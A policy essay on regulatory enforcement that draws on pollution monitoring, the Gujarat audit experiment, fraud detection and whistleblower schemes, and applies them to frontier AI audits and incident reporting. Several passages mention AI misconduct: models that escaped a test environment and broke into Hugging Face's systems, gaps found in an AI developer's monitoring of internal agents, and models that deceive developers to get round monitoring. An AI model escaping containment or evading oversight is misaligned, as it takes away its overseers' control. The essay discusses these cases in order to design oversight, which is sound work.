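A company that knows when the regulator will look can behave well on that day only. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, measured this in American air monitoring. To save money, the EPA let many monitoring sites sample the air for fine particles only one day in six, and it published the calendar a year ahead. Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013, which also covered the other five days, and found 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones.

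The gap rose above 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had recently been clean. Sites with daily monitoring showed no six-day cycle, and the cycle disappeared at other sites after their monitors closed. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all of these patterns. Local governments may have helped to coordinate the cuts, since a county that breaches the limit faces costly restrictions. On days when the monitors were running, cities were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less.

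The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) tested for the same problem with data from 2014 to 2020. Near monitors that ran one day in three, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when they were off. The result for one-day-in-six monitors was inconclusive, so the evaluation supports Zou's general finding without confirming the original estimate. Pollution was also about 4% higher when daily monitors were off. Daily monitors have no scheduled days off, so a public calendar can't explain that difference, but local agencies could be switching them off when they expect bad air. The Inspector General's office did not accuse any specific site of cheating. It recommended that the EPA restrict access to the calendar and use other pollution data to look for suspicious gaps, and the agency agreed to both.

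A frontier developer with an inspection due in March could monitor its internal AI systems carefully until the inspector left, and put off a risky experiment until April. Surprise visits remove this option and need not cost more. An inspector who has a 1 in 26 chance of visiting in any given week makes two visits a year on average, the same number as one who comes every January and July, but the developer can never rule out an inspection that week. Similarly, a developer that knows exactly which questions the regulator will put to its model can train the model to answer them well without removing the underlying danger.

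Continuous measurement is another solution, and it may not cost much more than occasional measurement. According to EPA figures cited by Zou, a particle monitor costs about $21,000 a year if it samples one day in six and $41,000 if it samples every day, so six times as many days of data cost about twice as much. AI developers already record much of the relevant evidence automatically in computer logs. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) consider unannounced visits but recommend that outside evaluators work inside developers continuously, because AI capabilities change so quickly.

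### How much misconduct goes undetected

To decide whether inspections are needed, a legislator would want to know how much misconduct comes to light without them. Official statistics can't be used to measure this because they count only detected cases. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected.

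Andersen audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001, along with about a fifth of large listed US companies. After the scandal, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had every reason to look for old problems. Journalists and investors searched them too. Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that had begun before this scrutiny started, so that companies could not yet have reacted to it, and compared former Andersen clients with other companies:

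detection rate under normal scrutiny ≤ share of other companies with exposed fraud / share of Andersen clients with exposed fraud

Suppose normal scrutiny exposes fraud at 2% of companies, and intense scrutiny exposes it at 6% of otherwise similar ones. Normal scrutiny then exposes at most a third of frauds. The share may be lower, because even intense scrutiny will miss some.

Estimates of the detection rate ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on the definition of misconduct. The researchers' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. From such detection rates and the number of known cases, they calculate that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

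"Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since companies settled these cases before any court ruled on them. The method also assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. If they had been, part of the difference would reflect extra fraud, and the true detection rate would be higher than 33%. Earlier research found that Andersen's clients did not have to correct their accounts more often than similar companies, which supports the assumption.

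If punishment always followed detection, a one-in-three chance of detection would deter the hypothetical developer facing the EU's maximum fine, whose threshold was 8.3%, but not the hypothetical deployer with a threshold of 40%. But large listed companies have auditors, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) and class-action lawyers looking for accounting fraud. Nobody outside a developer has a similar incentive to look for skipped safety tests, or the access to do so. Without inspections, the detection rate for broken safety commitments is probably well below a third.

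Companies' own files suggest that official statistics miss even more of the less serious misconduct. *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, examines confidential records from several large multinationals. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* compares the rate in its headline with the rate public enforcement data would suggest, about one case per company every four years and four months. The ratio, roughly 450 to 1, overstates how much wrongdoing regulators miss, because internal files include matters that no regulator would pursue. But the files show that large companies often hold evidence of misconduct that the public never sees and that an inspector with access to internal records could read.

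### What an inspector could see at an AI company

An inspector checking whether a developer has followed its safety framework would start with the published promises and look for evidence that each was kept. If the framework promises biological weapons tests on every new model, the inspector first needs a complete list of models, which computing logs can help provide. The inspector would then match each model to its test results, check that the tests came before the release, and read the records of how managers decided to go ahead.

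| Evidence | What an inspector could check | How a violation could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Whether the developer ran every promised test, on which version and when | The developer changed the model after testing it |
| Computing and training logs | Whether there were undisclosed training runs, and whether the claimed tests used a plausible amount of computing power | The logs leave out some data centres |
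| Logs of internal AI use | Which unreleased models the staff use, what those models may do and whether monitoring was on | There are far too many logs to read |
| Minutes and release decisions | Whether managers followed the framework or overrode objections | Managers settled the matter in conversation |
| Staff interviews | Whether daily practice matches the documents | Employees fear for their jobs |

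*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that examiners search the documents for cases in which the framework stopped or changed a decision, and for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. If the framework has never delayed anything, that doesn't prove a violation, because the models may all have been safe. But after a dozen releases it would be a good reason to look more closely.

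Even with good access, an inspector will miss things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of confidence that an outside examination can provide. At the lower levels, examiners rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out serious deception only at the highest. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its systems.

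Two early examinations give some idea of what outside inspectors can find at AI companies. In March 2026, one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally. Charnock and colleagues report that the tests uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both developers had agreed to the examinations, so neither case shows what an inspector could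 find at a company determined to hide something.

The European Commission can compel frontier developers to submit to inspections, but it has only begun to use its powers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These powers may reach models that a developer uses only internally, since Andrš argues that the AI Act can cover models that were never publicly released (*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). That might be enough to examine a handful of developers, but the Office also has to find out what to investigate. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the act through Parliament,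 complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

Deployers are easier to inspect one at a time. For a hiring tool, an inspector could check whether the employer told applicants about it, whether a trained person oversaw it and what it did with each application. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that the EU's rules on high-risk systems will require deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If an authority inspects an employer once every five years and finds six months of logs, it can review only a tenth of the time since its last visit. Requiring three years of logs would let the same visit cover six times as much, although privacy law may limit how long an employer can keep applicants'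 data.

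## Third-party audits and who pays the auditor

In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the company nor the regulator checks the company's compliance. A law can compensate for the shortage of inspectors by requiring every company to pay for such an audit. A private auditor may also know more about AI than anyone the state could afford to hire.

An audit leads to punishment only if the auditor finds the violation and reports it, and the authorities then act on the report:

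chance of punishment = chance of finding × chance of honest reporting × chance of official action

Suppose an auditor has a 60% chance of finding that a developer skipped safety tests, and the authorities punish half of the violations reported to them. If the auditor reports 90% of what it finds, the developer's chance of punishment is 27%. If the auditor reports only 20%, the chance is 6%. The hypothetical developer facing the EU's maximum fine had a deterrence threshold of 8.3%, so only the auditor that reports 90% would deter it.

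Auditors have an incentive to be lenient when the company they examine chooses and pays them. A company that dislikes its report can hire a different auditor the next year, and an auditor known for leniency will attract more clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when a regulator removes that incentive.

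### A market for false reports in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, which thought pollution inspections were failing, ordered many of the state's most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit in three different seasons, measure the plant's pollution each time and send a report to the plant and the regulator.

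The scheme's safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

By 2009, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors often can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator largely ignored the reports because it didn't believe them. Industry groups went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored the reports.

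To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent teams from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same plants. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, but the independent teams found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the independent teams found only 19% in that range. An auditor inventing a reading has reason to choose one just under the limit, because the plant then passes without looking suspiciously clean.

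Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, and a plant would hardly have paid an auditor to overstate its pollution. The auditors probably wrote down plausible numbers because that was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

### What the reform changed

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

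Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool regardless of the findings, enough to cover the cost of the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. Half of these backchecks took place within ten days of the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

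In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as measured by the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000. Higher pay depended on matching the backchecks, not on finding violations, so auditors could not earn more by inventing problems.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of plants under the new system as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

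About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depends on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when those readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because those plants had long records of violations. That seems reasonable, but the smaller figures are useful as a lower estimate.

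The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plants that cut their pollution were the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its costly penalties for them. More truthful audits made little difference to plants that expected only a letter from the regulator.

The parallel experiment with extra inspections reduced average pollution by about half as much as the audit reform did, although the margins of error are wide enough that the two effects could be the same size. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the audit reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

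### Why the parts are hard to separate

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, and the sample was too small to test each one alone. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, backchecks or pay for accuracy.

Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as accuracy pay began, with no similar jump at the other plants. That suggests the bonus mattered, but all auditors under the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so another change that year could have caused the jump. There is also weaker evidence that, under the old system, auditors reported more accurately at plants that had recently been backchecked.

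A simple condition helps to explain why the changes might need each other. An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly if

q × L ≥ B

where q is the chance that somebody exposes a false report, L is what the auditor then loses, and B is what it gains by lying (repeat business, a bribe or work it can skip). Consider an auditor that expects to earn a $1 million profit from a developer in each of the next four years, and would lose the client by reporting a violation. B is then $4 million. If the chance of exposure is 20%, a false report must cost the auditor at least $20 million. A young audit firm worth $5 million is judgment-proof at that level, and without any rechecks no penalty would be large enough.

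If a regulator picks the auditor, B no longer includes repeat business. The auditor might still save $200,000 by skipping some of the work, but a $1 million loss would be enough to deter it. Backchecks are therefore much more effective when the company can't choose its auditor. Raising auditors' pay without checking their work would probably achieve little, because they could keep the extra money without doing better work.

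The setting limits what legislators elsewhere can infer. Gujarat's audits were so corrupt that they had a lot of room to improve, and its regulator did punish plants, about one in ten of which had lost water or power in the year before the study. Pollution limits are numerical, so a second team can check an audit by repeating the measurements with the same equipment. Under either system, about 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been among them. The experiment also lasted only two years, and backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

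### Auditors and rating agencies in finance

Finance relies heavily on outside examiners paid by the companies they examine. Listed companies pay their own auditors, and bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how payment affects ratings. In one, Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that played a large part in the 2008 financial crisis. A business-oriented team issued the ratings, and an internal team monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Since both teams worked for the same agency, a lack of expertise there can't easily explain the difference.

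Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The agencies may have used different methods, but that alone would not obviously explain why the gap would widen with the value of the client. The study did not assign payment at random, so its evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to small audit firms in a badly run market.

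Large auditors with valuable reputations have more to lose from a false report. But Arthur Andersen had such a reputation, and many frauds at its clients came to light only after the Enron scandal.

In response, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced inspections of auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation, decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. It inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and others at least every three years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator, also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not include that requirement in the Act.

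A PCAOB inspector mainly reviews the auditor's own records of selected audits, while Gujarat's backchecks took new measurements at the plant. Reviewing the records should catch an auditor who skipped a step, but it is less likely to catch one who filled in every form with plausible but invented data, as many auditors in Gujarat seem to have done.

Reformers have also tried changing when clients pay. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which clients would pay rating agencies upfront. An agency paid upfront has less to gain from promising a good rating on the current deal, but it may still favor the client in the hope of winning the next one.

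### How the AI schemes compare

Illinois's yearly audits start in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also promised audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Brundage and colleagues have published the most detailed proposal for how such audits should work.

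| | Gujarat reform | Illinois, from 2028 | White House Accord | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer | The company | Left open, but standard contract terms should stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed rate and later by accuracy | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | No published rule on fees | Left open, with a call to explore alternatives to payment by the developer |
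| Who rechecks the work | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody | Nobody, under the published commitments | An "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation |
| What the auditor can see | The plant, during scheduled visits | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Left to the companies | Model internals, training, computing, management records and staff, depending on the depth of the audit |
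| Who sees the result | The plant and the regulator | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | The company's board | The board and executives in full, and sometimes regulators; others get a summary or redacted version |

#### Illinois

The Illinois act addresses the most blatant conflicts of interest. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the findings. The audit report must describe the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts, list everyone who worked on the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature.

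These rules don't remove the auditor's hope of repeat business. A developer can pay this year's fee in full, whatever the auditor reports, and then hire someone else next year. The act also doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client. In that respect it is weaker than Gujarat's old system, which failed despite a three-year limit.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find and fix problems early. This is sensible advice, and following it would benefit the public, but a trial would also let a developer learn how strict an auditor is before hiring it for the actual audit.

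Few suitable auditors will be available at first. Latham & Watkins point out that traditional financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. A small market also makes auditors more dependent on each client. An audit firm with four equally valuable clients loses a quarter of its revenue if one leaves, whereas a single audit team in Gujarat could serve up to 15 plants.

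Illinois could fix much of this without building a new system. The state's emergency management agency can already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. The legislature could add audit fees to that charge and let the agency assign the auditors. Random assignment every year would be wasteful because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about auditing company accounts and suggest longer assignments for complex clients. A nonrenewable three-year term would give an AI auditor time to learn without giving it a reason to please the developer.

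#### The White House Accord

The six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance with the Accord. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

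The companies agreed that their boards would independently review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)). Such a review could help when a team hides bad news from the directors. It would do little when the directors themselves prefer a fast release, and a board cannot fine its own company.

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The comparison with Gujarat supports this objection, since a company that decides what its auditor examines can avoid scrutiny even from a strict auditor by leaving awkward subjects out of the contract. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The Accord does get auditors into these companies a year before Illinois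 requires them. But the same auditors may well compete for the Illinois work in 2028, when they will already have an interest in keeping these companies as paying clients.

#### The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Of the three schemes, Brundage and colleagues' gives the most weight to auditor independence. They want auditors to disclose all financial ties to developers, and they want a cooling-off period for people who move between the two. They also want auditors to set their own criteria instead of just confirming the tests a company has chosen. A finding would lapse automatically once the assumptions behind it no longer held.

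They model their "auditor of auditors" on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval, and it could revoke auditors' accreditation. In the condition above, this raises both q and L, because a bad audit is more likely to be discovered and an auditor that loses its accreditation loses all its clients.

The proposal says that the field should urgently explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but it doesn't commit to one. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and might benefit from more demand for audits. That's no reason to dismiss the proposal, which asks for tighter control of auditors than Illinois imposes. The Gujarat results suggest settling who selects and pays auditors before a large industry grows around the existing arrangement, as one did in accounting.

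### What a backcheck of an AI audit could test

Backchecks could be more precise for AI audits than for factory audits. A plant's pollution changes from day to day, so an auditor and a backchecker can both be honest and still get different readings. But an AI developer can save an exact copy of the model the auditor tested, so a second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests with the same settings. A large discrepancy would then be hard to explain away.

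The second team would need the same access as the first. Illinois lets a developer bar its auditor from taking notes or copying material and require the auditor to work on its premises. These restrictions make sense for model weights that a thief could use, but they might leave too little evidence for anyone to check the auditor's conclusions later. A law could require the developer to securely preserve everything the auditor relied on, including the tested model, until the time for a backcheck had passed.

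Backchecks work less well for judgments. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether managers had good reasons to override a safety team's warning. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, each would have a reason to write what they expected the other to write. It is therefore best to tie pay to accuracy only for facts that a second team can verify, such as whether a test took place before release and what score the model got.

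### Getting the result to someone who can act on it

Even a truthful audit changes little if nobody acts on it. In Gujarat, the regulator received the auditors' readings and could close a plant. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives a report from which the developer may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. But the most serious failures may involve the details a developer can lawfully redact, such as how someone could get around a safeguard against weapons research.

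Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is also too small to deter the hypothetical developer, even if its auditor is honest. An Illinois audit would have to work mainly by influencing other readers, such as customers, insurers and investors. They too will see the redacted version, so the auditor's statement of whether the developer "substantially complied" may influence them more than the details. Giving the Attorney General the full report would be a simple improvement, provided the office could keep it secure.

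### Audits of companies that use AI

Deployers resemble the plants in Gujarat more closely than frontier developers do, because they are numerous, many are small, and auditors can measure some of their violations with a standard test. An auditor of a hiring tool can calculate its rejection rates for men and women, and a second team can repeat the calculation from the same records. New York City already requires audits of hiring tools but leaves employers to arrange them.

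A state could instead collect a fixed fee from each employer, draw the auditor at random from an approved list and recheck a fifth of the results. If an audit cost $10,000 and a recheck cost $5,000, the rechecks would add $1,000 to each employer's fee, for a total of $11,000. That is a modest increase, and it would give the state some reason to believe the results.

Many employers buy the same software, so the state could save money by having one auditor examine each product at its developer. Auditors would still need to look at how employers use the software, because a tool that treats groups equally with its standard settings may not do so after an employer changes the cut-off score or adds its own questions. Auditors could do these smaller checks on a random sample of employers each year, which would spare most small businesses the cost of a full audit.

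## Incident reports, whistleblowers and leniency for those who confess

Inspectors and auditors search for violations that some of the company's staff already know about. If a developer skips promised safety tests, the engineers who should have run them know that day, while an outsider needs access to internal records to find out. A government can try to get this information by offering lighter penalties for confessions, requiring companies to report incidents, or protecting and paying employees who come forward.

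### When confessing pays

A company that cares only about money compares the cost of confessing with the expected penalty for silence:

a company confesses if C ≤ p × (F + R)

Here C is everything that confessing costs, including the reduced fine and any lost business. The right-hand side is the expected penalty from before.

Suppose the hypothetical developer has already skipped its tests, and the only loss it fears is a $600 million fine. The regulator cuts the fine by 90% for companies that confess, so confessing costs $60 million. If the chance of punishment is 5%, staying silent costs $30 million on average, so the developer stays silent. If the chance is 15%, silence costs $90 million on average, so it confesses. At 5%, it would confess only if the discount were more than 95%. Leniency therefore can't replace inspections, because it works only on companies that already fear discovery.

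Leniency would give companies almost no reason to confess under California's $1 million maximum penalty. If the chance of punishment is 5%, a company that stays silent faces an expected penalty of at most $50,000 per violation, so complete forgiveness saves it no more than that. Confessing would probably cost more in legal fees and bad publicity.

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) identify two advantages of rewarding confessions. The government saves the cost of detecting people who turn themselves in, and those people face a fixed penalty instead of an uncertain one. If the reduced penalty is just below the expected penalty for staying silent, violations are deterred about as well as before. In the example with a 15% chance of punishment, the penalty for those who confess would be slightly less than $90 million.

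A more generous discount can weaken deterrence. If confessing costs only $60 million, a developer that gains $75 million by skipping tests will skip them and then confess, although the $90 million expected penalty would have deterred it. The regulator can prevent this by also taking back whatever the developer saved.

### Cartels and the race to confess

The best-known leniency programmes deal with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. In August 1993 the US Department of Justice rewrote its leniency policy so that the first company to report a cartel and cooperate fully could escape criminal prosecution, along with its cooperating managers. Applications then rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

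Offering immunity only to the first company to confess makes each cartel member fear that another will confess before it does. Suppose a member faces a $100 million fine and a 10% chance that the authorities find the cartel on their own. If it stays silent, its expected fine is $10 million. If it also sees a 30% chance that another member will confess first, its chance of punishment rises to 37% and its expected fine to $37 million.

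A surge in applications doesn't prove that the policy deters cartels, because there might be more cartels, and nobody can count the undiscovered ones. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) therefore applies a mathematical model of how cartels form and collapse to all the charges that the Department of Justice brought against cartels over 20 years. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump soon after the change. If it also deters cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because fewer cartels are left to find. Miller found both patterns, and his estimates imply that detection rose by roughly 60% and the formation of new cartels fell by a similar share.

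This is decent evidence, but it compares one country before and after one change, so something else that happened in the 1990s could explain part of the pattern. Brenner's study of the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme found no sign that the programme made collusion harder. Its data ended in 2003, too early to learn much about the stronger version that the Commission adopted in 2002.

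Leniency for the first to confess also fits AI only loosely. A developer that skips its own tests has no co-conspirators who might confess first, although its staff could report it. The approach fits hiring software better, since the developer and the deployer may both know that a tool discriminates. A state could waive the penalty for whichever of them reported the problem first.

### Reduced penalties for environmental violations

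The EPA's leniency policy, in place since 1995, is closer to the AI case because it applies to single companies. If a company finds a violation through its own audits, the EPA waives the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. The company must generally disclose the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60, and must have found it before the government or anyone else did. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. The EPA can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule, which addresses the problem of companies violating first and confessing later.

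Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This is what the formula predicts, since recent enforcement raises the apparent value of p and immunity lowers C. But regulators hadn't chosen their targets at random, so some facilities may have disclosed more because they had more to disclose.

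The disclosures themselves are less encouraging. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found itself, and the self-reported ones were typically minor and often involved missing paperwork. A similar policy for AI might bring in many confessions about late reports and few about skipped safety tests. That would still be useful if it freed investigators for serious cases. But an agency that spends its time processing confessions may investigate less, which would weaken the threat that made companies confess.

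### Who uncovers fraud, and whether to pay them

An employee can report a violation that the company would never confess. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many employees knew something and kept quiet.

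Employees who expose fraud have good reason to fear retaliation. Among those whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Money seems to encourage employees to come forward anyway. Under the federal False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, and health-care companies bill the government heavily. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but it's hard to see why else the share would be about three times as high in health care.

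In 2010, Congress extended whistleblower payments to securities violations. When a whistleblower's original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money collected. Tips rose from about 3,000 in the 2012 fiscal year to about 12,300 in 2022, and the SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion.

Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowing with companies where state laws had already made it possible, and estimated that the programme cut the probability of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but this comparison is better evidence than the number of tips, which can rise without fraud falling.

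Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to go further and pay the first cartel member or manager who brings hard evidence of an undetected cartel. Such rewards could attract weak or invented claims. The SEC pays whistleblowers only after collecting a penalty, so a false tip earns nothing, but staff still have to review it.

Copying the SEC's percentages into California's frontier AI law would achieve little. The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which wouldn't clear the SEC's threshold for paying a reward. Without the threshold, the maximum fine would earn an informant between $100,000 and $300,000. An AI researcher may have far more than that at stake. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing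 to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. By contrast, 10% of a $600 million EU fine would be $60 million, which would tempt almost anyone. Rewards for AI informants therefore need either much larger fines or a separate fund with a fixed minimum payment.

### What developers must report

California and New York both require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

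| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
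| Discount for companies that confess | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | None |
| Payment for informants | None | None |

New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but the more important difference is when it starts. If engineers see worrying logs on a Monday, a developer in California might argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigation ended three weeks later. In New York, the reporting period may start that Monday.

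Both states define an incident in the same narrow way. The definition covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if the event causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The only incident that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer whose most dangerous model is stolen therefore has nothing to report under this definition until someone gets hurt. A model breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, may not count either. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and widening this definition would be an easy first step.

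### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, but they must withhold a report from any director or officer accused in it.

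SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A product engineer who learns that colleagues skipped safety tests the company had promised must rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, including violations of SB 53, so it would probably protect the engineer. It may not protect an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law.

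SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees otherwise find such disputes very hard to win. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. SB 53's protection might not have helped her, since it doesn't cover concerns about child safety unless they involve catastrophic risk or a breach of the act.

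New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although Sayidali and colleagues note that the state's general whistleblower law, unlike most, protects more than reports of illegal conduct. In Europe, the AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, the EU's rules against retaliation have covered reports of AI Act violations only since August 2, 2026.

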